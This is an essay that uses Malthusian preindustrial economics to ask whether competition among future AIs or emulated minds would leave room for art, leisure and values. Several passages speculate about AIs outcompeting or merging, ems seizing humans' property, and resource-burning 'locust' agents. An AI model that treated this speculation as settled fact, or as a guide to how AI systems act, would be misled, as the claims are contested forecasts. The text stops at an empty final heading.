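# Did Preindustrial Competition Leave Slack? Malthusian History as Evidence about Competing AIs

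## The preindustrial economy and the meaning of slack

For most of recorded history the typical person farmed and was poor. The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, in *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus* (2023), puts the usual standard of living between 3000 BC and AD 1500 at roughly $2.50 a day in today's terms. People lived about 25 years on average and were about four inches shorter than people are now. He finds no significant difference between the start and end of that period, although technology improved about sixfold. Population growth absorbed the gain. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Robert Malthus, who described the mechanism in 1798.

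The same societies built temples, cathedrals and public baths, kept days of rest, and fed priests and poets who did not farm. In a later essay, *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, DeLong grants that art, ideas and empires grew before 1500, and that the elite's living standards kept rising while the median person's did not. It is not obvious how people so close to the limits of their food supply sustained any of this. Either they had some slack, meaning resources they could spend on things they valued without losing out to people who spent less on them, or the temples and holidays were more useful than they look.

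Some people who think about the future of AI care about the answer because they expect similar conditions to return. The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed on The Jim Rutt Show, describes a world of "ems", his word for software emulations of human brains that can do human jobs. Factories could make them so fast that their wages would fall to near subsistence, where he says human wages have been for most of history. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2025) estimates that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, describes the worry that very intense competition would eliminate leisure, beauty and even consciousness because they are inefficient. Preindustrial people lived on something like the wage Hanson has in mind, so their history is a natural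 place to look for what such a life leaves room for.

### How the Malthusian model works

Clark (2007), in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, gets the whole system out of three assumptions:

1. The birth rate depends on custom, and rises with income.
2. The death rate falls as income rises.
3. Income per person falls as population grows.

The assumptions about births and deaths are easy to accept when applied to poor people, who marry sooner and lose fewer children when they eat better. The assumption about income rests on the fixed supply of land. Clark gives the example of a farmer alone on fifty acres, who does best by letting cattle or sheep fend for themselves. With a second worker he can keep milk cows, with more workers he can grow grain, and with more still he can turn the land into a garden, manured and hoed. Each step raises the output of the land, but each extra worker adds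 less than the one before. By 1800 one acre was enough to support a family in coastal China and Japan, while England had nearly twenty acres for every farm worker.

If population starts out small, land is plentiful, so income is high, births exceed deaths, and the population grows. Growth lowers income, which reduces births and raises deaths until the two are equal. If population starts out too large, deaths exceed births and the process runs in reverse. The point where population settles is the Malthusian equilibrium, and the income people have there is subsistence. The level of subsistence depends only on how births and deaths respond to income, so a better plough increases the population but has no lasting effect on income.

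Some arithmetic may help. Let income per head be

y = A / √N

where N is the population and A stands for technology and the quality of the land. Take A = 10,000 and N = 10,000. The square root of N is 100, so income is 100, and suppose that 100 is also subsistence, which keeps the population steady. A new technique then raises A by 20%, to 12,000. Income jumps to 120 and the population starts to climb. At 12,100 people income has slipped to about 109. At 14,400 people the square root is 120 and income is 100 again. Output has grown by 44%, the population has grown by 44%, and nobody is richer than before, although the generations alive during the climb did eat better. The general rule is that the equilibrium population equals (A / subsistence)², so a factor of 1.2 in technology becomes 1.2² = 1.44 in people. The textbook version in CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*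 uses a slightly different curve and comes out close by: output per farmer rises from 500 to 600 kilograms of grain, and the number of farmers grows from 1,500 to 2,100 before output per farmer is back at 500.

By the same logic, taxing people to build temples reduces the population in the long run, but not the average person's income after tax. Clark imagines a king who takes a tenth of everyone's income and wastes it on palaces, cathedrals, armies or a large harem. At first his subjects are poorer and more of them die. But with fewer people on the land, income before tax rises until income after tax is back at subsistence. In the square-root example, people keep 0.9A / √N, so the population settles at 0.9², or 81%, of its old size.

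Given the assumptions, this seems right as a point about welfare. But the basic model leaves out rival kingdoms. A king with 19% fewer subjects can raise fewer soldiers, which could matter a great deal if a neighboring king builds nothing.

### Two kinds of check, and the long-run figures

In the 1807 edition of his *Essay on Population*, Malthus divided the checks on population into positive checks, which raise deaths through famine, disease and war, and preventive checks, which lower births, mostly through late marriage and celibacy. He thought lack of food was the ultimate check, but almost never the immediate one except during a famine. In his view, the immediate checks were usually customs and diseases, some caused by scarcity and some not.

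A stronger check of either kind raises the income at which population holds steady. Clark's table of Malthusian "virtues" therefore includes violence and bad sanitation, and his "vices" include peace and cleanliness. But the two kinds of check affect life expectancy differently. In a steady population, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the birth rate, so 33 births a year per thousand people imply a life expectancy of about 30 years, and 20 births imply 50. Late marriage therefore raises both incomes and life expectancy, while plague raises incomes but shortens lives.

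DeLong thinks that the positive check overwhelmingly limited the population of ordinary families in the agrarian age, and he explains this by their need for surviving sons. In a strongly patriarchal society, a widow with no living son had hardly anyone to secure her a share of anything. With population growing at about 2% per generation, the average woman had 1.02 sons who lived to have children of their own, and by chance alone about one woman in three had no such son. Families therefore used extra food to raise more children, as insurance against being left without a son. He pictures six or seven live births per woman, with just over two of the children surviving to reproduce.

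Births and deaths nearly balanced over the long run. Clark estimates that world population grew from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800, which works out to an average of about 2.005 surviving children per woman, although women can bear twelve or more. Even the more successful countries stayed close to two between 1300 and 1800, with averages of 2.095 in Norway and 2.049 in England. Iceland averaged 1.930, and its population shrank. DeLong's growth figures are a little higher because they leave out the very slow growth of the foraging millennia. He estimates that world population rose from 15 million in 3000 BC to about 480 million in 1500, which is roughly 8% per century, or a doubling about every 900 years. Settler populations on open land, such as the English and French in North America, tripled in about fifty years.

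DeLong's numbers also fit the square-root rule. Population grew 32-fold, the square root of 32 is about 5.7, and he estimates that technology grew sixfold, or 4% per century. The match is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because in *Yes: Pre-Modern Economies Were Meaningfully "Malthusian"* (2023) he sets the strength of resource scarcity in his model at the value that yields the square root. He may well have derived the technology figure from the population figure.

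The population figures don't prove the model either. An average so close to two shows that something held numbers down, but wars and plagues unrelated to hunger could have produced the same average. We need other evidence to determine how strongly births and deaths responded to income.

### Subsistence is well above starvation

Subsistence income is the income at which a population is stable, and in most of these societies it kept people above the brink of starvation. Clark compares England in 1400 and in 1650, when the population was stable and income was therefore at subsistence. A farm labourer's daily wage was worth about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Two pounds a day, or 2,400 calories, will keep a labourer alive and fit for work. He usually had a family to feed, clothe and house as well, but even the 1650 wage left some margin.

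The subsistence level depends mostly on custom. DeLong (2022), in *The Solow-Malthus Model*, calls the equilibrium "sociological, or socio-political, more than bio-economic". A population needs more income per head to replace itself if women marry late, if many never marry, if families kill or underfeed their daughters, or if the local army cannot keep raiders out.

He then separates subsistence from a second quantity. Leaving aside a small correction for technical progress, his equilibrium is

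income per worker = φ × subsistence

where 1/φ is the share of output that goes to necessities, the things that help people survive and have children. If a fifth of output goes elsewhere, φ is 1.25, and income settles 25% above subsistence and stays there. (Clark's "subsistence income" is the total at which births equal deaths, so it includes whatever labourers spent on beer and ceremonies. The two usages agree when people spend everything on necessities.) The gap that φ opens up is where temples and poets have to fit. DeLong puts a well-decorated pot in it, since the decoration does not get any more food into anyone. He also puts in a "rapacious upper class", and the taste for living in cities, where plagues spread more easily.

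### What counts as slack

That is a strange collection, and it shows how much people can run together when they say that preindustrial societies had slack.

The claim that the preindustrial economy had slack may mean only that most people had more than they needed to stay alive. The English labourer of 1400 did, by a wide margin. Yet at that wage, and given the customs and diseases of the time, the English population was only just replacing itself. If the Malthusian model is right, removing that margin would have made the population shrink until wages recovered. In that sense, the population needed the whole income to maintain its size, even though a labourer could have survived on less.

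Slack may mean surplus, which is output beyond what the population needs to replace itself, no matter who holds it. Settled agrarian societies had plenty of it. Clark estimates that land rents and returns on capital made up perhaps half of all their income. An aristocracy could live on this income while making everyone else only a little poorer in the long run, if at all, because sharing the rents equally would just have increased the population. In 1798 the Duke of Bedford lived in far greater luxury than the labourers on his estates. But a surplus can be spent on archers and walls as easily as on music. Even a rich lord has no slack if he must spend all his rents on soldiers to keep a neighbour who does the same from taking his land.

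Slack in the strict sense is the part of the surplus that its holder can spend on things that do not help him survive, multiply or win, without being displaced by someone thriftier. This is the sense that matters for the worry about AI, and it is much harder to measure than the other two. DeLong's φ does not isolate it, because φ covers everything that fails to feed or multiply the typical family, and some of that may have helped even an upper class that took far too much win wars against other upper classes.

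A custom counts as slack only if it persisted despite using more resources than it returned. Clark puts the working year of English farm labourers around 1810 at 300 days, with Sundays and the occasional other day off, which leaves about 65 days without work. If rested men ploughed better, some of those days did not reduce the harvest, and a rival village would have gained nothing by abolishing them. The days were slack if they reduced the harvest substantially and villages that kept them still survived for centuries beside villages that did not. Cathedrals raise the same question, since they may have been pure expense, or they may have drawn pilgrims and made people readier to pay their taxes.

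A custom's survival does not show whether there was slack, because the custom would have survived either way. One also needs to know what resources it used, what it brought in, and whether a rival could have exploited the difference. A wasteful custom can also last a long time because displacement is slow. DeLong allows that the long run in a Malthusian economy can take up to 500 years to arrive, so twenty generations might keep a feast that competition would eventually eliminate, without being able to tell.

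There are roughly three answers. One is that competition eventually removes slack. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) argues that when competitors can gain an edge by giving up something else they value, they are under pressure to do so, and that only spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this back.

Slack can also mean that things people value survive despite Malthusian pressure. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2009, thinks that people who can afford to raise only two children could still have wonderful art, science and entertainment, since the price of children limits how many they raise, but the price of fun can keep falling.

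The remaining answer is that the Malthusian premise is wrong, or at least wrong over any span of time that people care about. *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), a post by a historian of Rome on the blog ACOUP, argues that preindustrial populations grew slowly and that new techniques, trade or a plague tended to arrive before they reached the Malthusian ceiling, so some "headroom" could last for centuries. DeLong, answering a similar objection from Rafael Guthmann, ran a simulation with only Malthusian feedback and random shocks. Living standards rose for 500 years and then crashed, which he takes to mean that long good times are no evidence against Malthus.

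## The case that competition removes whatever does not help to compete

Alexander illustrates his argument in *Meditations on Moloch* with a story about rats on an island. The first few to arrive find plenty of food, and they live long, idle lives and make art. Their descendants multiply until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Its members die at a slightly lower rate, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art, even if they all still like it. Any sect that takes art up again soon dies out.

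The argument rests on four premises:

1. Competitors differ in how much they spend on things other than survival and growth, and their descendants or imitators take after them.
2. Competitors can multiply faster than the resources they live on.
3. Resources therefore run short, and some competitors lose out.
4. Whatever a competitor spends on other things slows its growth.

If all four hold, the thriftiest competitors gradually replace the rest. Even a tiny use of resources that doesn't help to compete eventually disappears, though this can take a very long time. Suppose one person in a hundred belongs to a thrifty group whose members leave 2% more surviving children than everyone else. The ratio of thrifty people to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 2% each generation, so the two groups are equal in size after about 232 generations, or 5,800 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With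 a 10% advantage, it takes about 48 generations, or 1,200 years.

Competition can work faster through conquest and imitation than through births. In Alexander's historical example, farming peoples displaced foragers even though he thinks hunting and gathering may have been the better life. The same process can happen among firms, where it doesn't depend on births. A garment maker who pays his workers more has to charge more for his clothes, and cheaper rivals then drive him out of business.

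Alexander gives a good example of the premise about inheritance failing. Quiverfull is a movement of Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they start at 2% of the population and have eight children per family while everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations. But they admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull families lost children at that rate, a couple with eight would have an average of only 1.6 who stayed in the movement, too few to replace the parents.

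### Why anything else has survived so far

Alexander has to explain why people still have art, weekends and friends. He gives four reasons.

One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they needn't compete. Then others arrive and multiply until the whale is gone. He thinks people today are living on a similar temporary surplus.

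Physical limits also restrict how far competition can cut food and rest, because a slaveholder who withholds food and sleep to save money soon gets less work out of his slaves. Rest that keeps up output in this way helps the owner compete, so it is not slack. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who found that ancient slave owners often paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom, and argued that they did so because it was profitable.

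Sometimes competitors can win only by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee get too bad or its wages too low, because it needs customers and workers. Alexander calls this arrangement fragile. If a baby boom left five workers competing for every job, the plantation could cut wages and make conditions worse. Workers in a full Malthusian economy would be in roughly that position all the time.

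Finally, competitors can coordinate. Governments, guilds and religions can impose a rule on everyone at once, so that nobody loses by following it, but outsiders do not follow it. A society that protects its customs from competition at home still faces foreign armies and foreign goods, and it must give up the customs, lose, or spend more and more on protection. Alexander suggests that a monarch escapes these pressures because he has already won every competition. That seems wrong about most actual monarchs, who still had rivals among neighbouring rulers, their own generals and their brothers.

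He expects technology to weaken all four restraints. A robot does not need sleep, and it can replace the coffee pickers whose wishes the plantation used to respect. And if people can copy workers, the workers could multiply fast enough to use up any spare resources.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, works out what such copying would do to wages. He imagines an upload (his earlier word for an em) who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even if it had to start out in debt for the price of its own computer. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wages of contract lawyers have fallen to the lowest she would accept. It would make little difference if most uploads refused to copy themselves, because a few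 willing ones could fill the market. A large share of all contract lawyers might be copies of her.

Few people today would agree to live at subsistence, but Hanson thinks such standards would keep wages from falling very far only if values stayed fixed. Uploads who accept a hard life would make more copies, and investors would seek them out to lend to. A copy also shares its original's values far more reliably than a child shares its parents', so uploads would mostly avoid the difficulty Quiverfull has in passing on its values. Hanson expects the uploads who remain to give up "frills" that do not raise long-run productivity enough to justify them. They would presumably still rest as much as their work required, since some leisure could count as an investment.

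In a later interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said that an em's wage must cover the cost of renting and running its hardware, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Copying makes the training share very small. If it costs $1 million to train a lawyer and there are 100,000 copies of her, each copy has to earn back only $10. The rest of the wage is mostly upkeep. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he pictures a worker whose salary just about covers a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power, an occasional spare part and an internet connection.

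Caplan, writing on Econlib, considers the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans over the past few centuries, but he thinks it would finally work for minds that people can copy like software. The research group Epoch AI makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do human work in general. In the short run, better technology might keep wages up even as the number of AI workers grows. In the long run, technological progress is likely to slow, and land and energy become the limits, much as land is in Clark's model. Epoch AI finds it highly plausible that human wages would then fall below what humans need to live.

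But these forecasts are about wages, and low wages do not rule out slack. Hanson expects the owners of real estate and of businesses that build or maintain the machines to grow rich about as fast as the economy grows. Like Clark's landlords, they could spend their income on music. The conclusion that no slack would remain also requires owners to compete as hard as workers do, so that those who spend on music eventually lose their property to those who reinvest.

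### The present as an exception

People in rich countries today live far above subsistence, but in his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that their wealth is a passing exception. Incomes have risen lately only because economies have grown faster than populations, and this can't continue indefinitely. Even if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while he estimates that the galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, also have far more children than their neighbours. So unless strong central controls prevent it, he expects population to catch up and most people to live near subsistence again, though he thinks they would still be basically happy.

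For now, people are rich enough to hold wildly false beliefs, spend money on things that do them no good, and still live long and pleasant lives. Hanson thinks that our hunting ancestors also believed plenty of false things, but that these beliefs rarely made them much worse off, because people that poor had to behave in ways that suited their world. He compares the future with these hunters but does not discuss the farmers in between, who were also poor and built the cathedrals.

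### Workers without minds

Hanson's ems still have minds like ours. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers what happens if minds themselves are an unnecessary expense. Uploads might start by renting an arithmetic module to do their accounts instead of learning arithmetic, and later rent modules for language and for making decisions. An upload who insisted on doing its own thinking would be less efficient and would gradually lose out to the others. The economy might end up full of very capable systems, none of them conscious. Bostrom calls such a society "uninhabited", because nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth.

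He does not say that this will happen. Perhaps a language module works well only with the arithmetic module it developed alongside, and the most efficient package of modules is about the size of a human mind. But he argues that we have no good reason to be confident of that. He also describes a milder outcome in which the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work, because jokes, sport and friendship no longer help anyone succeed.

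An obvious reply is that people were never efficient in this narrow sense. Our Stone Age ancestors probably danced and decorated things too. Biologists explain a lot of extravagance as advertising. For example, only a healthy peacock can maintain a huge tail, so peahens do well to choose mates that have one. If future competitors also need to advertise, some art might survive.

Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many displays in nature are for attracting mates, and a mind that reproduces by copying does not need a mate. Auditors might also be able to inspect a mind directly, as lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches. And some displays are not worth having, such as those of Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, who competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth.

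A medieval king could not send his rivals audited accounts, so a palace may have been the cheapest way to show them how many men he could afford to hire. If so, the palace helped him compete and was not slack.

### Races that everyone would stop, and values that are a handicap

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith complains that Alexander does not properly separate two problems. One is that competition sometimes leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. The other is that it sometimes favours one side's values over another's, even if nobody wastes anything.

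An arms race is the usual example of competition that hurts everyone. Two states each build weapons because the other does, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith's larger example is a race to colonize space in which everyone burns up resources to get there first. The solution is an agreement each side can trust the other to keep. Both sides want one, and although it may be very hard to get, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

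According to the strategy-stealing argument, good values would not lose even if nobody wasted anything in races like these. In Paul Christiano's version (*The strategy-stealing assumption*, 2019), whatever an AI whose goals conflict with ours could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different goals. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally make out of them, so caring about happiness does not put the utilitarian at a disadvantage.

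The assumption can fail for fairly ordinary reasons. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, have vulnerable people to protect, or stop to think while someone more reckless goes ahead. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, adds that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

Carlsmith's most worrying case is an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he calls a locust. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to make paperclips would gladly agree not to do this, because it could use the galaxy for paperclips. But a locust has no reason to agree, because burning galaxies is what it wants and no deal can offer it a better outcome than racing to expand. Carlsmith thinks the only remedy is to stop such agents from arising or growing strong, which may require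 a frightening amount of central control.

He admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, since he can pick the values that would do the most damage. The outcome also depends on whether attackers have the advantage. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it using few resources, locusts may not take much from people who reserve some for other purposes.

Strategy stealing has another difficulty, which is important for history. The utilitarian keeps up with the paperclip maker by putting off happiness until the competition is over. If the competition never ends, she has to put happiness off forever and lives just as a locust would. A lord who has to spend all his rents on soldiers is in the same position.

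### What this implies for the years before 1800

Preindustrial societies met the argument's premises reasonably well. Land was scarce, people could multiply much faster than technology improved, and children mostly kept their parents' customs. So if the argument is right, no surplus should have lasted unless it was used to compete. Lords would still have collected rents, but they would have spent them on soldiers, walls, heirs and allies, or on displays that won them some of these. Temples and holidays would have survived only where they helped a society compete at least as much as they hindered it.

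This view is hard to test fairly, because Alexander's four restraints can be used to explain away almost any luxury that survived. Feasting after a plague could reflect spare resources. Sunday rest could meet a physical need, or follow from a rule that the Church imposed on every village at once. The best evidence against the view would be a wasteful custom that survived for a long time in a community with thriftier neighbours.

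The size of the expense matters too. Only about 180 generations passed between 3000 BC and AD 1500. In that time, a thrifty group with 2% more surviving children per generation than everyone else would have grown from 1% of the population to about 26%, so customs that used few resources could have lasted through the whole period even if the argument is correct. Large expenses are better evidence, especially those of the landowning elite.

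A custom can survive even as its followers fall behind. Bostrom points out that a group can keep its numbers, or even grow, while its share of the world's people and wealth steadily shrinks. So the survival of lavish societies is not enough to refute the argument. If the argument is right, a frugal state should usually have ended up with more land than a lavish neighbor of similar size and skill.

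## The case that valued things survive at subsistence

Caplan and Hanson agree that population growth could eventually push most people's incomes down to subsistence, but they claim that people can live well on very little. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has a different reason for hope. He argues that competition created most of what people value, and that more competition need not destroy it, because things like love and fairness survive by helping people compete.

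### Expensive children and cheap pleasures

In *Good News About Subsistence* (Econlib, 2009), Caplan argues that subsistence limits how many children people can have rather than how much fun they can have. He expects children to become so expensive, relative to entertainment and art, that anyone who had one fewer child could buy an enormous amount of fun instead. Most people would stay at subsistence because they cared a lot about having children, not because anyone forced them to work day and night. In a post a few days earlier (Econlib, 2009), he had argued that economics is about value rather than matter, so a shortage of atoms need not stop people who are happy with virtual goods from getting what they want.

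However, a couple needs two surviving children to replace itself. If every couple in a community of 1,000 people gave up one of the two, the community would halve each generation and have about one person left after ten generations.

Caplan proposes that families who want more than subsistence have fewer children and put the money they save into a trust that owns land and other assets that gain value as population grows. He accepts that such families would become a small fraction of the population, but they would not die out as long as they replaced themselves.

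One reader of the post pointed out that the plan works only while the total population keeps growing, because once growth stops, a family whose share of the population falls by half has also lost half its members. Another expected the majority to demand a share of a small, rich minority's wealth. In the Middle Ages, the family would also have had to worry about armies.

Caplan later made a calculation that counts against his plan. In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, he supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing the property of biological humans. Ems think so fast that many generations would pass in a year, so he put the risk at around 40% a year. Small risks add up for trust funds too. A landed family with a 5% chance of losing everything in each generation would have only about a 13% chance of still owning its land after 1,000 years.

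His argument works much better for pleasures that require almost no resources, such as singing and storytelling, than for cathedrals. Suppose families who never sing or tell stories have 0.1% more surviving children than everyone else. If they start at 1% of the population, they need about 4,600 generations, or 115,000 years, to become half of it. So we should expect to find songs in any preindustrial village, whether or not they were useful.

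### Whether poor people enjoy their lives

People keep asking Hanson why a future of trillions of ems near subsistence doesn't horrify him. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, he repeats his earlier answer that "poor folks do smile". He thinks poor lives usually contain plenty of joy, although less than rich ones, and that most poor lives are well worth living. He recommends a documentary about Haiti, whose makers remember houses full of relatives, playing outside with friends, and stories that each generation told the next. These pleasures all cost little money, which fits Caplan's argument.

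Hanson also cites a survey in which the five happiest nations were Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. This is weak evidence about life at subsistence, since Mexico and Puerto Rico are many times richer than medieval England was. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), which draws on other surveys, reports that people in poorer countries are less satisfied with their standard of living, and that people living in poverty do not romanticize it.

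Smiles are also hard to interpret. Graham, who works with happiness surveys, describes a poor peasant who says he is happy because he has got used to his condition or has never heard of anything better. An essay from Brookings reports that Afghans are 20% more likely than Cubans to smile on a given day, and explains this by people's ability to adapt to almost anything, including crime and bad health. The peasant's cheerfulness is real even if it comes from adaptation, but whether it makes his life good depends partly on whether we judge his life by how it feels to him or by what he would choose if he knew the alternatives.

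Part of the disagreement is about how to add up lives. As Caplan understands him, Hanson cares about total welfare rather than the average. On that view, a huge number of modestly good lives can be better than a small number of excellent ones, so a crowded future needn't be sad.

Even if Hanson is right, happy peasants don't show that there was slack. A labourer could love his children and enjoy his evenings while spending every penny on keeping the family alive.

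### Who gets to be an em

In the passages of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson describes em life as poor but fairly comfortable. Ems would spend much of their time working, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or sudden death. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging. Poverty would bring less shame, because nearly everyone would be poor. Ems could have excellent entertainment in their free time, and could retire comfortably and indefinitely once they could no longer compete.

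Retirement seems not to fit an economy where competition has removed slack, since a retired em uses hardware that a working em could use. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson says that a subsistence economy mostly produces the minimum its workers need. Pensions and entertainment would have to come out of whatever is left.

Caplan's main objection is about which people employers would copy. Hanson often predicts ems' behavior from typical human behavior, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most robot-like people they could find, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, em society would be roughly the opposite of most of what Hanson describes.

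Caplan also asks why the owners of ems wouldn't use pain to make them work. Hanson answers that employers today almost never do this, which suggests that pain isn't very useful for motivating people in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that free workers would quit. When workers couldn't quit, as in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany, their masters used pain freely, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. This seems like a good reply, because Hanson's evidence comes from people who can leave, and ems might not be able to.

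Hanson tries to reassure readers by reminding them that subsistence wages have been common. Caplan doubts this would comfort a middle-class parent whose child was about to earn a subsistence wage.

Caplan thinks biological humans would do well in the em era, because they would own most of the wealth and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to take it from them. He hopes the era comes, though he thinks it extremely unlikely. Hanson replies to another reader that owners might have less control than this suggests, and asks how much stockholders really control public companies.

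The objection about copying also limits what we can learn about AI from Caplan's own good news. A peasant couple who liked feasts could choose to hold one and accept the consequences, but someone else decides whether to copy an em, and may never copy one that would rather have fun than work.

### Values that came from competition

In a December 2025 keynote, Millidge discussed a future in which trillions of AIs compete and none takes over. Alexander worries that such competition would eliminate everything we value. Millidge replies that humans evolved under harsh Malthusian competition, so if competition always destroyed values like ours, we wouldn't have them.

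Millidge first considers plankton, which exist in great variety even though they all live on sunlight in much the same water, where we might expect one superior kind to replace the rest. One reason is that an organism has limited energy and can't be the best at everything, so specialists do well. Another is frequency-dependent selection: when one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, and it loses its advantage. This is a good argument against expecting competition to make everything the same. But variety isn't the same as value, and Millidge grants that plankton presumably don't have values.

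He suggests how each human feeling helped our ancestors compete. Friends help each other when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity lead animals to explore and learn. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Societies then teach more abstract values, such as charity, justice and piety, which help large groups cooperate. These values spread because a group whose members cooperate can beat one whose members fight each other.

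Millidge thinks slack had little to do with the survival of valued things. He says that when competition eases, creatures drift, and since most changes away from an optimum are bad, they mostly become less fit and acquire strange traits that nobody values.

That is plausible for genes, which mutate at random, but people spend spare grain on things they already like. Perhaps humans evolved to enjoy music because singing together made groups closer. A lord with grain to spare could then hire a choir that sang far better than group bonding required. In that case, competition would explain why people like music, but they would still have needed slack to have so much of it.

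### When cooperation pays

A standard example from game theory shows why Millidge expects cooperation to win. Two traders can each deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If they meet only once, each gains more by cheating, whatever the other does.

If the two traders meet ten times and both play tit-for-tat, starting out honest and then copying whatever the other did last time, each gains 30. A trader who cheats a tit-for-tat player every time gains 5 the first time and 1 each of the other nine times, for a total of 14. Millidge favours a forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

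He lists six conditions under which cooperation like this would produce values like ours. AIs might fail to meet several of them:

| Condition | Why it matters | What might be different for AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The weak can band together against a bully | One AI might become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Both sides can benefit from a deal | An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have little to offer each other |
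| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | AIs that can read each other's minds might not need those values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats suffer for it later | AIs may remember better, but they might also merge, so that there are no longer separate agents to keep track of |
| Communication | People can negotiate | AIs would probably do better than humans, by sending each other their internal states |
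| Limited computing power | Simple rules like "do not steal" save effort | A clever enough AI could work out afresh each time whether stealing pays |

Millidge thinks AIs might cooperate even better than humans do. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would try to take the throne. An AI might avoid this risk by sending a copy of itself. But if AIs cooperated too well, they might all merge into a single mind, with no competitors left to keep its values in check. Millidge hopes that, to get others to join, such a mind would have to offer values that many of them could accept.

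Medieval villagers met his conditions fairly well. They were about equally strong and dealt with the same neighbours all their lives, so a cheat would soon get a bad reputation. Lords and labourers were much less equal, and labourers had few ways to punish a lord who cheated them. So the argument gives more reason to expect kindness between neighbours than between lords and labourers.

### Who benefits from cooperation

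One commenter on the talk points out that competition has produced cooperation among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other creatures "is not encouraging". People cooperate well to raise and slaughter pigs, and the pigs gain nothing because they have nothing to bargain with. Humans might be in a similar position among much more capable AIs.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) makes the more hopeful argument that evolution would push very advanced AIs towards cooperation. It notes that humans seem to have become less violent and less prejudiced against other species. But it also predicts that cooperation will increase with safety and wealth, and competitors at subsistence would have little of either. If people become kinder to animals when they are safer and wealthier, that is a reason to want slack.

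Another commenter distinguishes friendship from cooperation that is merely useful. Someone who helps you only because it is useful will betray you once it isn't, and someone who helps out of a useful habit may take only a little longer, because people easily drop habits when their circumstances change. The commenter wants friendship valued for its own sake to exist far into the future, but doubts that competition between AIs would produce it. An AI that understood strategy well enough could cooperate, explore and even act angry whenever this helped, without caring about any of it.

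A third critic compares such AIs to corporations, which can make agreements and have reputations to protect. The critic grants that this makes them useful, but says a world of only corporations would be dead. A defender of the talk concedes that competition doesn't always produce good things, and claims only that it can and that it did in human evolution.

I think these objections weaken Millidge's hopes for AI more than his account of history. People in 1400 had inherited the capacity for real affection. A few centuries of competition between villages could hardly have removed it, and would mostly have changed their customs instead.

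### What to look for in history

If Caplan is right, people at subsistence should have kept spending on pleasures that never earned back their cost. Cheap pleasures should appear almost everywhere, and expensive ones mainly among people with secure property. Families with expensive tastes might still leave fewer descendants than their neighbours.

If Millidge is right, the art and religion that lasted should turn out to have been useful. Groups that kept their festivals should have cooperated better than groups that gave them up, and customs that were pure waste should have disappeared.

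A custom can seem more or less useful depending on how far ahead we look. *What is "subsistence"?* (2009), a blogger's reply to Hanson, makes a similar point about survival. The blogger needs little more than a stable temperature to survive the next few seconds, but to live until the Sun becomes a white dwarf, he would also have to overcome ageing. Similarly, a feast that wastes grain this winter might bring help from the neighbours in a famine ten years later.

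Alexander would also expect lasting customs to be useful, so finding that religion's benefits outweighed the resources it used would not settle his disagreement with Millidge. They disagree about how much of what people value is useful enough to survive. The finding would not show that preindustrial societies had slack either, although it would mean that some things people valued could survive without slack.

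## How tightly population growth held living standards down

Alexander, Caplan and Millidge disagree about what can survive at subsistence, but all three assume a population living at that level. If population growth cancelled every gain in income within a generation or two, a village that wasted grain was risking lives. But if this took centuries, many villages had food to spare for long stretches, and their festivals are poor evidence about what hard competition allows.

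### Denser countries with similar incomes

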